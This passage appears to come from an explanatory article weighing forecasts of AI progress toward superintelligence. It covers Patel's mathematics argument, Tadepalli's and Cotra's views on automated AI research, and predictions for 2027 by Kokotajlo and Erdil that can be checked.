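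Patel's most important indicator is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect ideas as mathematics, and depends less on new theory. The comparison suits finding ideas better than testing them. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, while a promising training method may need a large and expensive run to show that it works at scale. The usage figures don't show how much faster the models improve.

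*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that even fully automated AI research may not quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. Companies may still have to collect data on other kinds of work, which METR's study of Anthropic did not examine. Just after METR published that study, Cotra calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

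Some of these forecasts can soon be tested. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If human researchers are still essential at the end of that year, the AI Futures forecast will have been too early. That alone would not show that a compute shortage was the reason, since OpenAI projected that its compute would grow quickly until about 2028.
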